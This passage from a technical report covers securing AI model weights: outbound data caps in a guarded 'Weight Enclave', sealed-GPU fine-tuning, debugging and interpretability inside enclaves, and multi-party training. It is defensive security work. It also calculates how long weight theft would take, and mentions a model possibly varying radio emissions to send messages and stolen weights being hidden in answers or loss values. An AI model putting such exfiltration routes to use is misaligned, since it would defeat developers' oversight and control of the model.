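A state can do all of this and can also afford the attacks that NVIDIA excludes, such as opening the chip package to reach the HBM. It might tamper with hardware before delivery, or try to steal or demand a chip maker's signing keys. With those keys, it could forge attestations without touching a server. Against a state, sealed GPUs are useful mainly as one layer of defense inside a guarded building that limits how much data can leave.

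## Guarding the facility and limiting what leaves it

A thief who controls every computer in a building still can't send data out faster than the outgoing cable allows. The Weight Enclave in the draft SL5 standard depends on this limit. Copying 1 TB of weights takes about 93 days at 1 Mbit/s and about nine days at 10 Mbit/s. Even the slower link can carry millions of text answers a day.

### Two zones with different rules

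Thiergart and colleagues divide the developer's protected network into two zones. The outer zone has no connection to the internet, but it can include several sites, such as an office in San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's device doesn't expose the data. The inner zone is the Weight Enclave. People and programs in the outer zone use the model through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers.

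This division lets researchers work far from the data centre. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert.

The zones also have different rules for software. Only tested and signed programs run inside the Weight Enclave. In the outer zone, a model that does AI research can write experiments and run them on confined machines before people have fully reviewed the code. Less dangerous models can run in the outer zone too.

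### From the chip to the building

With sealed GPUs, the custody boundary encloses the CPU enclave and the GPU, so software has to encrypt the weights each time they move to another machine or a disk. A Weight Enclave puts the boundary around the whole zone, so training machines can save new versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, and inference machines can load them without the weights leaving it. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so training data can enter at full speed once the developer has screened it for malicious content.

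Interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, also has to happen inside the facility because it produces far more data than text generation. Researchers often record the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If a model has 60 layers and each passes on 8,192 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, the recording takes up about 1 MB per token, which would take eight seconds to send over a 1 Mbit/s link.

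Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators with built-in protections as well as a secure facility, so a developer that follows the whole draft should expect some of the overhead of sealing. An owner who relied only on the building's security could run ordinary GPUs and avoid the slowdowns that sealing causes.

Moving the boundary to the building also makes security depend more on its staff. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

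### How long a theft takes

Dividing a terabyte (8 trillion bits) by the cap gives the shortest possible time to steal that much data over the network. The table compares this time with the amount of text the same link could carry, at about four bytes per token and 50 tokens a second for each reader.

| Outbound cap | Time to copy 1 TB | Tokens per second | Simultaneous readers | 500-token answers per day |
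|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 31,250 | 625 | 5.4 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 312,500 | 6,250 | 54 million |

These estimates assume that the server sends text in large blocks. If it sent each token in its own internet packet, at least 40 bytes of addressing would accompany every four bytes of text, and the link would carry about 90% less text.

An intruder who takes over a server can switch off a bandwidth limit set in its software. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want separate hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody detects the intruder. The intruder also has to share the link with legitimate traffic. If answers to users fill 90% of a 1 Mbit/s link, copying 1 TB through the rest takes about two and a half years. To steal the weights faster, the intruder would have to displace users' answers, which people would notice, or hide pieces of the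 weights in those answers. For this reason, the draft adds monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic.

The cap slows a theft but does not prevent it, and 93 days is not long for attackers who are expected to work for years. The cap protects the model only if defenders find the intruder within that time or the model loses most of its value by then. A cap of about 250 kbit/s would stretch the theft of 1 TB to a full year and still allow roughly 1.4 million 500-token answers a day.

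A limit on the total amount sent would be stricter, because a thief couldn't get around it by waiting. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), an early version of the idea, suggests that in the extreme case such a limit might protect the weights even if an attacker fully controlled the inference servers. For a 1 TB model, a 500 GB limit would allow 250 million 500-token answers, after which the developer would have to replace the model or stop serving it.

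### Compressed weights, small models and adapters

The cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. This quickly stops being true as the stolen file gets smaller, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls in those cases.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 93 days | 9.3 days |
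| The same weights rounded to four bits | 500 GB | 46 days | 4.6 days |
| 70 billion weights, one byte each | 70 GB | 6.5 days | 16 hours |
| 8 billion weights, one byte each | 8 GB | 18 hours | 1.8 hours |
| A LoRA adapter 1/256 the size of the largest model | 3.9 GB | 8.7 hours | 52 minutes |

Rounding the weights halves the time needed to steal them but usually reduces their quality. The thief would first have to run a compression program in a zone that accepts only signed software. This is a real obstacle, but a developer should not rely on it when setting the cap.

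No practical cap on the link's speed would slow theft of the 8-billion-parameter model enough. To make the theft take 93 days, the developer would have to limit the link to 8 kbit/s, which could serve only five readers at a time.

If an adapter's base model is secret and stays in the Weight Enclave, the adapter alone is of little use to a thief. But if the base is public, the adapter is the owner's only secret, and an outbound cap does almost nothing to protect it.

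Someone who already has an older version of a model could steal only the weights that have changed since then. Hu and colleagues shrank reinforcement-learning updates the same way, by including only the changed weights. Changes add up over many updates, so the older the thief's version, the more weights they would have to steal.

Some valuable secrets are too small for any cap on outgoing data to stop. Thiergart pointed out that an important research idea may fit in a couple of lines of code. A model's answers are valuable too, because a competitor can train another model on them.

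### Public services with heavy output

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 GB a day, or an average of 56 Mbit/s. A link of that capacity could carry 1 TB of weights in 40 hours. A large public service today probably produces much more text.

Splitting the service among ten sites would allow a cap of 5.6 Mbit/s at each, so a thief at one site would need almost 17 days to copy the weights. But a thief who had broken into all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in the original 40 hours. The developer therefore has to consider the combined capacity of every site that holds the same model.

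Images and video make the problem worse. A 1 MB image uses as much of the link's capacity as 500 text answers of 500 tokens each, and one ordinary video stream can exceed 1 Mbit/s.

The SL5 design avoids the problem by not serving the public. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether any inference could continue at that security level. The 2026 draft allows inference for internal use. A developer could cap the data leaving a public service without adopting the rest of the standard, but the cap would have to be high enough for the service's busiest hours.

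### Sending less out

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to stay under a low cap:

- Put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the Weight Enclave.
- Remove the model's reasoning from its responses. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, this makes the output 11 times smaller.
- Combine results inside and send out only the totals or the information that someone needs.
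- Have the model write a high-level plan for an experiment, and let less capable models outside turn it into code.

The first method adds software that someone has to test and sign. Removing the reasoning also means any program that checks it for signs of misbehaviour has to run inside. The last method saves the most when an experiment requires a lot of code, but the weaker models may carry out the plan badly.

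### Radio signals and disks

A cap on network traffic is useful only if the weights can't leave another way. The draft requires interlocking doors at every entrance, bans wireless devices from the protected areas, and doesn't allow anyone to be in those areas alone.

Computers also give off radio signals that can reveal the data they process. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary these signals to send messages. They call for metal-shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across a wide range of frequencies. It isn't settled whether every rack needs shielding this strong, or whether a Weight Enclave should have its own building, a room or only a set of racks.

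### Moving weights between sites

A developer can have several Weight Enclaves, but the draft doesn't allow a direct network connection between them. Any transfer too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted disks. This is quick for a single model. If a courier delivers a 1 TB model in eight hours, that matches a 280 Mbit/s link. Sending the same model over a 1 Mbit/s link would take 93 days.

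Training is much harder to do when a courier carries the data, because machines training one model together normally exchange results at every step. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that sites could do reinforcement learning separately and exchange their updates on disks once a day. If a training step took ten minutes, each site would complete 144 steps between deliveries. The system described in the Laguna report accepts answers only from a version of the model at most ten steps old, so daily deliveries would probably need a substantially different training method.

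The draft leaves open whether a long-distance connection can be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If it can, there may be a case for relaxing the rule.

The other major drawback is that the developer has to commit early. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to, but preparing a suitable building and chips takes years. Construction would have to start before anyone knew whether the models would need this much security.

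In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and argues that they are unlikely to exist without US government support. He proposes starting with small pilot sites that can run inference but not the initial training of large models. These sites would test the technology, and could also take in a model that proved critical only after its developer had trained it elsewhere.

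### What developers have said about outbound limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. These limits were among more than 100 security controls for its new model, Claude Opus 4. In a longer report, Anthropic called them more experimental than its other main controls. To introduce them, the company had to work out how data left its internal systems, which helped it detect attacks.

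Anthropic said it aimed to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. This is less ambitious than the SL5 cap, which has to work even if nobody notices the theft. The report added that the company might eventually have to keep weights on isolated networks.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed limits on outbound data first among its notable security controls. It described its weights as "multi-terabyte", and larger weights take longer to move out under such limits. Its protections were not meant to stop state attackers or insiders with persistent access to the weights. Anthropic describes the limits without giving figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

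Anthropic also considered testing a stricter system, in which staff would use models only through interfaces, even for research and training. The February 2026 proposal appears in *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's security plans. The proposed system resembles the Weight Enclave in separating the weights from the people who work with them. Anthropic chose two other projects instead, including a small simulation of research on isolated networks.

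Anthropic's view of isolation changed during the year. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, initial discussions had left the company sceptical in May that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not focused on corresponding physical security. It did not report the results, but said it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

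The SL5 draft's contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer of Google DeepMind. Their involvement shows interest in the standard, but not that either company limits outbound data in this way. Nevo wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's published safety framework did not commit to concrete security measures, and that Google DeepMind planned only for RAND's second security level, even for models that could help cause mass casualties.

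## Fine-tuning without taking the weights out

An owner can fine-tune a sealed model without exposing its weights if the training program runs in an enclave and encrypts everything large it writes. In tests on eight-GPU servers, sealing cut the throughput of ordinary training by about 10–21% and of LoRA training by 30–32%. The effect on engineers' work may matter more, because someone has to approve each change to the training code and several standard debugging tools stop working.

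Fine-tuning is simplest when one organisation owns the base model, the training data and the fine-tuned model, because a single key policy can cover all three.

### One training run, step by step

The owner can extend the key-release method used for serving as follows.

1. **Approve the training program.** Reviewers audit the code, build it reproducibly and add its measurement to the key service's policy. This permission is separate from the one for serving enclaves.
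2. **Release the base key.** The training enclave attests its CPU and GPUs, receives the base model's data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.
3. **Bring in the data.** The training examples arrive encrypted under a different key, which the key service releases to the same enclave. The owner signs a list of the files' hashes so that nobody can substitute other data.
4. **Train.** The enclave reports only a few numbers, such as the time per step and the loss, which measures the model's error.
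5. **Seal checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can resume after a crash. The enclave encrypts each one under a new data key, has the key service wrap that key, and writes the file to ordinary storage.
6. **Evaluate.** A test program inside the enclave runs the new model on questions it did not train on, and releases only the scores.
7. **Seal the result.** The enclave encrypts the finished weights or adapter under a new data key, which the key service wraps with a key encryption key used only for that version. Destroying the checkpoints' keys then makes any leftover checkpoint unreadable.

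The sealed result can then go to the servers like any other update.

After a crash, a hostile host could give the replacement enclave an old checkpoint. As with old model versions, the key service can refuse to unwrap outdated keys, as long as it records the latest step number.

Tinfoil (2026) describes a service that works much like this. Its customer Workshop Labs fine-tunes open models on other people's sensitive data in enclaves with up to eight H200 or B200 GPUs. The data enters the enclave encrypted, and the tuned weights never leave it. Nobody, including Workshop Labs, can log in to the enclave remotely. The base models are public, so the service protects only the data and the tuned weights, but the same steps would protect a secret base model.

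### What training has to store

Serving a model requires only the weights and the users' context. Training also requires gradients, which show how each weight should change, and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that changes the weights. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. Training commonly uses 16-bit numbers for most arithmetic and keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates.

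| What training stores | Bytes per weight | For 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1.12 TB |

This is 16 times the 70 GB needed to serve the same model at one byte per weight. Training also stores activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until it has used them to compute the gradients. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, so the job fits on one server with roughly 340 GB left for activations.

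LoRA needs far less memory. The base weights still take up 140 GB, but an adapter 1/256 the size of the model has about 270 million weights, so its gradients, higher-precision copy and averages add less than 5 GB.

A full checkpoint contains the precise weights and both averages, which total 840 GB. Each of eight GPUs would send 105 GB to the CPU, which takes about 10 seconds over a 10 GB/s sealed link. Stopping for that long once an hour would take up 0.3% of training time. The CPU then has to encrypt the file again for storage, which takes about a minute on one core at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, or a few seconds on 16 cores. In its *Secure AI Operations Guide*, NVIDIA (2025) recommends version 3.5.0 or later of the OpenSSL encryption library, which uses newer processor instructions to encrypt faster.

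A popular way to save GPU memory is to move optimizer state to the CPU's memory when the GPU doesn't need it, but sealing can make this too slow. Fireworks AI, which sells training and serving, used this method to cut peak GPU memory by more than 40% without slowing the training of a 30-billion-parameter model on eight H200s. The optimizer's two averages for a model of that size take up about 30 GB per GPU, so moving them over a 10 GB/s sealed link would take three seconds in each direction at every step. By comparison, an entire sealed training step took 2.4 seconds in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests.

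### Why training code is harder to approve

Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed loader for serving will rarely need changes. But researchers constantly change training code to adjust how it mixes data, calculates the loss or divides the model among GPUs, and every edit needs a new approval. If each approval took two days, a team trying ten changes would spend four working weeks waiting.

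There is also more code to audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners to minimize third-party software in an enclave. Verma and Drean's training tests used PyTorch, the Transformers library, NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel and its communication library NCCL, each of which depends on further packages. Asad and Grunseid used a development version of NVIDIA's TransformerEngine, and such software changes from week to week.

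A serving enclave has no reason to send out 70 GB, so an outgoing file of that size is a warning sign. But a training enclave writes files that large whenever it saves a checkpoint, so the auditor has to confirm that every large file passes through the encryption routine before it reaches the disk. In a guarded facility, checkpoints can stay inside the Weight Enclave, and a cap on outgoing data remains useful.

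Dividing the program in two could reduce the number of full audits. A small core would handle the keys, files and network, and would rarely change. The researchers' code would run in a restricted area without access to them, and could send out only a few numbers per step through the core. A malicious change could still hide pieces of the weights in the reported loss, but at four bytes a step, a run of 10,000 steps would release only 40 KB, a tiny fraction of the model. Reviewers could then check most research changes lightly, provided that no flaw let code escape the restricted area.

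Tinfoil makes frequent changes easier to trace by recording each release in a public log, along with the hash of its software image. Reviewers can see what ran and when, but they still have to judge whether it was safe.

### Weights that even their owner must not read

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave both fine-tuning and interpretability research out of their design. Their two options for keeping weights from the owner's own staff are hardened training servers and training inside an enclave, which have different drawbacks.

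Engineers keep their usual tools on hardened servers, and the GPUs run at full speed. But it is hard to be sure that the owner has destroyed every readable copy afterwards, because a training run leaves checkpoints, temporary files and backups. A late checkpoint is almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

Training inside an enclave leaves no readable copy to delete, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't describe how to build such a system.

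The hardened-server option suits a new model better than one that is already sealed, because fine-tuning a sealed model this way means unsealing it for every run. An owner who fine-tuned for three days each month would have readable weights on ordinary servers about a tenth of the time.

### What sealing adds to training time

Two companies that sell confidential computing have published results for real eight-GPU servers. Asad and Grunseid report the extra time per step, while Verma and Drean report lost throughput, so the table gives each result in both measures.

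| Test | Throughput lost | Extra time for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid: 41B dense model, B200s, bf16 | 12% | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid: 41B dense model, B200s, FP8 | 20% | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid: 43B mixture-of-experts model, B200s | 10% | 11% |
| Verma and Drean: Gemma 4 31B, H200s, full fine-tuning | 18% | 22% |
| Verma and Drean: Gemma 4 31B, H200s, LoRA | 32% | 48% |
| Verma and Drean: Llama 3.3 70B, B300s, full fine-tuning | 21% | 27% |
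| Verma and Drean: Llama 3.3 70B, B300s, LoRA | 30% | 42% |

Asad and Grunseid trained their own models with NVIDIA's Megatron software. They attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. On four GPUs, they measured that encryption makes an all-reduce take about 19% longer. If that also held for eight GPUs, all-reduces could explain a 13% longer step only if the unsealed GPUs spent around 70% of their time waiting for them. That would be a lot for a well-tuned run, so slower kernel launches probably account for some of the slowdown.

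Their explanation of the result for FP8, an 8-bit number format, is also doubtful. They argue that FP8 shortens the arithmetic, so encrypted traffic takes up a larger share of each step. But without sealing, their FP8 step took 14.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 13.95 seconds with bf16, a 16-bit format. The version of FP8 they used tracks the largest values in each layer and may share them between GPUs, so the cause could instead be many small exchanges. Their advice to use bf16 still holds for this set-up, since bf16 was faster both with and without sealing.

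Verma and Drean ran each configuration once with sealing and once without, and took the median speed over roughly 80–100 steps. They may have measured larger slowdowns than Asad and Grunseid did because their steps involved less computation, which left less time to hide delays. The Llama recipe's name suggests that it used SQuAD, a set of short reading-comprehension questions, whereas Asad and Grunseid's dense model had about 14 seconds of work per step.

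#### Why LoRA loses proportionally more

For each weight and token, full fine-tuning performs about two operations in the forward pass, two to carry the error back through the layer, and two to work out how the weight should change. LoRA skips the last two for the frozen base weights, which saves about a third of the arithmetic. The CPU still has to launch most of the same kernels, plus some small ones for the adapter. As Verma and Drean explain, the delays therefore stay similar even though each step involves less computation.

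To estimate roughly how much this explains, suppose a full fine-tuning step takes 3 seconds unsealed and the same step with LoRA takes 2. The 21% loss that Verma and Drean measured for Llama then corresponds to an added delay of 0.8 seconds. Adding the same delay to the LoRA step gives a loss of 28.5%, close to the measured 29.7%. For Gemma, the same method predicts 25%, well below the measured 32.3%. The adapter's extra kernels or differences between the two recipes, such as batch size, may explain the rest.

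LoRA is still faster than full fine-tuning when the weights are sealed. In the Llama example, a LoRA step takes 2.8 seconds and a full fine-tuning step takes 3.8. Larger batches or longer training examples should reduce the percentage slowdown from sealing with either method.

### The study that found a 41-fold slowdown

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California report a much higher figure in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They found that sealing made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters.

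They studied data-parallel training, in which the GPUs process different examples and then combine their gradients through all-reduces, passing chunks around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and at every step each GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the one it receives. Lee and colleagues count encryption and decryption at both stages as 4(*n* − 1) operations. GPT-2 XL's gradients were split into 142 all-reduces, so each training step on four GPUs required

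4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 cryptographic operations.

None of this ran on a sealed multi-GPU server. NVIDIA hadn't released a suitable driver, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs to imitate the encryption. They checked these against a real sealed H100, and the results for language models differed by 1.3% on average. But that check used a single GPU, so it couldn't test the gradient exchange between GPUs, which caused the slowdown.

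NVIDIA's hardware handles traffic between GPUs differently. Hopper servers don't encrypt it, and sealed Blackwell GPUs keep more than 80% of their normal bandwidth. The workload also made the result worse, because GPT-2 XL processed one example per GPU at a time, which left very little arithmetic to do during communication.

Combining the gradients into fewer, larger transfers cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times. (Lee and colleagues also report that this made the sealed run 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7 times, not 3.03.) A different method, which divides the weights among the GPUs instead of copying them, took only 21% longer on two GPUs. The 41-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to sealed training on current servers, though the advice to use fewer, larger transfers still applies.

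### Models too large for one server

The largest models need more than one server for full fine-tuning. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) write in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that fully fine-tuning this model, with its almost 3 trillion parameters, puts extraordinary stress on their training, communication and storage systems. At 16 bytes per weight, it would need 48 TB of memory before counting activations, or about 21 servers with eight B300s each.

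Gradients sent between sealed servers have to pass through the CPUs, which encrypt them in software. Lee and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck. If a 70-billion-parameter model were copied onto two eight-GPU servers, each GPU would send 17.5 GB of gradients and receive another 17.5 GB per step. At 10 GB/s, that takes 1.75 seconds if sending and receiving overlap and 3.5 seconds if they don't, plus network time. The gradients of a LoRA adapter 1/256 the size of the model would take about a hundredth of a second.

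*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) argues that large models are impractical to train inside enclaves. Its system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary machines and records hashes of intermediate results. An enclave later repeats selected parts of the calculation, so a customer can check that the provider did the fine-tuning correctly without seeing the weights. AFTUNE doesn't hide the weights from whoever runs the training machines, so it can't replace sealed training.

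The claim that such fine-tuning is impractical is also too broad. Verma and Drean mention that Tinfoil, working with Workshop Labs, measured post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters, on sealed Hopper servers. Full fine-tuning would need about 16 TB of memory, far more than one of Tinfoil's eight-GPU enclaves has, so they presumably trained only a small set of weights. Tinfoil expects larger private training runs to become possible with enclaves that span several machines on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware.

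### Debugging without a readable copy

Engineers normally find slow code with profilers, which record what the GPU is doing, and faulty code with debuggers, which pause a program to show its contents. Both can reveal protected data. NVIDIA's operations guide says confidential mode blocks Nsight Systems, the company's main profiler. Asad and Grunseid found that the profiler still ran but recorded no GPU activity. NVIDIA doesn't support Nsight Compute, which examines individual kernels, in any confidential mode, and its early release notes rule out the debugger cuda-gdb.

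For performance work, NVIDIA offers a mode called CC-DevTools, which allows some profiling and tracing. The GPU's attestation report shows when this mode is on, so the key service can withhold the real weights. Engineers can instead use random weights of the same shape. The program then runs the same kernels and moves the same amount of data, which is enough to find most memory errors and slow operations. Tinfoil similarly keeps its debug mode in an isolated enclave.

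Random weights won't reproduce a fault that depends on the real ones, such as a loss that suddenly rises after 8,000 steps. To investigate such a fault, engineers need diagnostics that reviewers have approved in advance. The training program could report the size of each layer's gradients and the number of invalid values. If the loss jumps, a new enclave can load the last good sealed checkpoint and repeat the steps with more of these measurements switched on.

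Some timing information is also still available on sealed servers. Asad and Grunseid suggest profiling the CPU side, marking stages of the program and measuring total throughput.

In November 2026, Tinfoil introduced Bunkers, enclaves for experiments and interactive work. An interactive enclave can hide data from the machine's operator, but anyone who can run any code where the weights are readable can also print them. An owner who wants to keep weights from its own engineers would still need to restrict what the session can send out.

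### Inspecting a sealed model

Interpretability tools can run inside an enclave too. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight sealed H200s. The test used *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that can read a model's activations and change them to steer its behaviour. Pour Demain's design also covers which experts a model uses and how its output depends on each part of the input. Controls at the enclave's exit limit and record what the auditor takes out.

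Sealing added 33–38% to the running time. Most of this came from switching off CUDA graphs, which was necessary because the tool's code can't run while the GPU replays recorded operations. The published timings separate this slowdown from the time added by sealing itself.

| Set-up | Unsealed | Sealed | Added by sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal serving with graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| Graphs off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
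| Graphs off, with the tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

These timings appear to come from another model, since McCann-Sayles and Verma give separate figures for GLM-5.1 of 6.7% for normal serving and 33.4% with the tool. Even without sealing, serving with the tool took 3.5 times as long as normal serving. Researchers already accept that slowdown on ordinary servers, so sealing is unlikely to make such work impractical. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off graphs only for the layers under study, which should reduce both delays.

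GLM-5.1 is an openly released model, so the test shows that the tools work at this scale but not that the exit controls would stop a determined thief. Those controls have to be strict because activations can reveal weights. Someone who records the inputs and outputs of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix for 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens can solve for every weight in it. At two bytes per number, the recording takes up about 268 MB, only twice the size of the matrix.

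An owner can avoid this by keeping raw activations inside the enclave and releasing only the results of an analysis. For example, a probe is a small classifier that reads a layer's activations and estimates something about the model, such as whether it is treating a statement as false. The probe gives each answer a single score, while the activations it reads would take up many megabytes. Researchers can train the probe inside the enclave and export its scores and accuracy, with a limit on the total number of results.

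## Fine-tuning when the model, the data and the adapter have different owners

Suppose a hospital wants to adapt a closed language model to its patient records, but the developer won't share the weights and the hospital won't share the records. If both trust the hardware, they can agree on one training program, run it in an enclave, and each release its decryption key only to that program. The closest working systems do only part of this. Some train an adapter on a public model, and others serve an adapter that someone has already trained.

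*ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a third party, a cloud company, runs the training on its own machines. This arrangement also suits sealed hardware. The hospital could attack the processor in its own server to copy the base model, and the developer could do the same in its own server to read the records. A guarded data centre owned by someone else keeps both of them away from the machine, but they then have to worry about attacks by its staff.

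### What each side has to check

The developer needs to know that:

- the hardware is genuine;
- no output of the program can contain the base weights, even in pieces;
- the hospital can use the adapted model only in approved enclaves.

The hospital needs to know that:

- neither the developer nor the cloud company can read the records;
- the program trains the promised base model, on all the records, for the agreed number of steps;
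- the enclave erases the records afterwards.

Attestation identifies the program, but someone on each side still has to read its code, which the developer may want to keep secret. *Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating software in the cloud, suggests a solution. In its example, a user, a model owner and a cloud company all distrust one another. The model runs in a private compartment that can communicate only with the compartment around it, which can't read the weights. The user therefore mainly has to trust the outer compartment and the software that separates the two. The example covers inference, but a hospital could use the same arrangement to confine training code it isn't allowed to read.

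### One program and two keys

The method for a single owner needs only a few changes.

1. **Agree on the job.** The parties sign a record with hashes of the program, the base model, the training data and the settings. The record also lists everything the program may output.
2. **Attest to both sides.** Each party checks the enclave over its own connection. The attestation includes a hash of the job record, so both know that the enclave is set up for the same job.
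3. **Release both keys.** The developer's key service releases the key to the base model, and the hospital's releases the key to the records. Neither party receives the other's key.
4. **Train and seal.** The enclave trains the adapter, tests it on records it held back, and releases the scores. It then encrypts the adapter and erases the records.

Training should run at about the same speed as any other sealed LoRA job. The main new risk is that a single forged attestation could expose both the model and the records, which makes a list of known processors even more important.

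### A two-sided service on Intel TDX

Li, Ma and Yan built a service with this kind of two-sided check and described it in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (November 2026). In their example, a specialist company owns an adapter, a client has confidential prompts, and a cloud company supplies the machine. The base model is public. Everything runs on a CPU inside a TDX virtual machine.

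The client and the adapter's owner each connect separately and send a fresh random number. Before releasing anything, each verifies that:

- Intel's signature is valid and the processor's security software is up to date;
- the machine started with Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned start-up software, and its start-up log matches the approved versions;
- the attestation covers the random number, the party's role and the public key of the connection it is using.

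The owner then sends the adapter's key, and the enclave decrypts the adapter in memory. The client sends prompts only after that. Tying the attestation to the connection should stop the cloud company from redirecting either party to another machine. But relay attacks have defeated other ways of tying the two together, so this one needs independent testing.

The service also hashes the base model, the tokenizer and the adapter in memory to check that they are the right files. It then loads those same bytes, so the host can't swap a file between the check and the loading. An adapter can load correctly and still do nothing if the program multiplies its effect by zero, so Li and colleagues check the scale factor before loading. They also confirmed that the adapter changed the output of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models.

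| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per request | 6.8 s | 11.1 s |
| Part of that time added by the service | 0.27 s | 0.26 s |
| Time from receiving the key to being ready | 19 s | 29 s |
| Memory in use on a 32 GB machine | 21.6 GiB | 29.3 GiB |
| Speed in a separate test | 3.3 tokens/s | 2.0 tokens/s |

The output matched, token for token, that of a plain program on the same virtual machine across 532 test cases per model. The plain program also ran under TDX, so the quarter of a second doesn't include the slowdown from TDX.

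The CPU is the main limit. A sealed NVIDIA H20 GPU ran the 8-billion-parameter model at 72 tokens a second, 37 times as fast as the CPU. The answers in this test averaged about 30 tokens and the timing includes reading the prompt, so longer answers should run at a higher rate on both processors. Li and colleagues consider the CPU version suitable for work that can wait, such as drafting minutes, and recommend a confidential GPU for interactive use of the larger model.

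The service handles one request at a time and one adapter per virtual machine. It doesn't prevent side-channel attacks, such as counting the instructions that the enclave executes. Routine maintenance can also interrupt it. When an automatic update changed three entries in the start-up menu, the checks blocked the release of the adapter's key, even though Intel's software was current. This is the correct behavior, but it means both parties have to approve every system update before the service can restart.

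The service doesn't train adapters. Li and colleagues trained theirs beforehand on an ordinary workstation, using public datasets. The hospital's job would need a hidden base model and far more memory, and serving the compressed 8-billion-parameter model already fills most of the machine. Workshop Labs trains in sealed GPUs, but on public base models. A developer could combine the two approaches, because the checks before key release don't depend on whether the program serves or trains.

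### Methods that rely less on hardware

#### Disguising most of the model

*ObfuscaTune* was an early attempt to train a closed model on someone else's data with only a small enclave. The enclave multiplies the data *X* by a secret matrix *R* and the weights *W* by its inverse. An ordinary GPU then computes

(*XR*)(*R*⁻¹*W*) = *XW*,

which is the correct result, without receiving *X* or *W* in readable form.

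GPT2-XL has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 5.2% stayed in the enclave. Accuracy on four sets of questions was within about one percentage point of normal fine-tuning. Training took 1.5 times as long for the smallest GPT-2 model and 4.3 times as long for GPT2-XL. A real system would probably be slower, because Frikha and colleagues used a second GPU to stand in for the enclave. They also left the adapter outside the enclave, on the cloud company's hardware. They argue that the method is secure because an observer has more unknowns than equations. This is weaker than a proof, and researchers have since broken several other disguises of this general type.

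#### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption would let the hospital send only encrypted records to the server. *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025) divides the work so that the server only multiplies encrypted data by the base weights. The data owner decrypts each result, adds the adapter's contribution, and encrypts the input to the next multiplication.

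One training step of Llama-3.2-1B on 16 tokens took 58 minutes on a laptop GPU, or 216 seconds per token. At that rate, a modest dataset of one million tokens would take almost seven years. The work divides well among machines, so 1,000 such GPUs could in principle finish in two and a half days. Frery and colleagues compared encrypted and ordinary training for only the first five steps, and the two runs matched closely.

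This method protects the records but would expose a closed base model. The data owner sees the input and output of every multiplication and, after enough tokens, can work out the weights from them. This is harmless if the base is public, as Frery and colleagues assume, but it rules the method out for the hospital's closed model.

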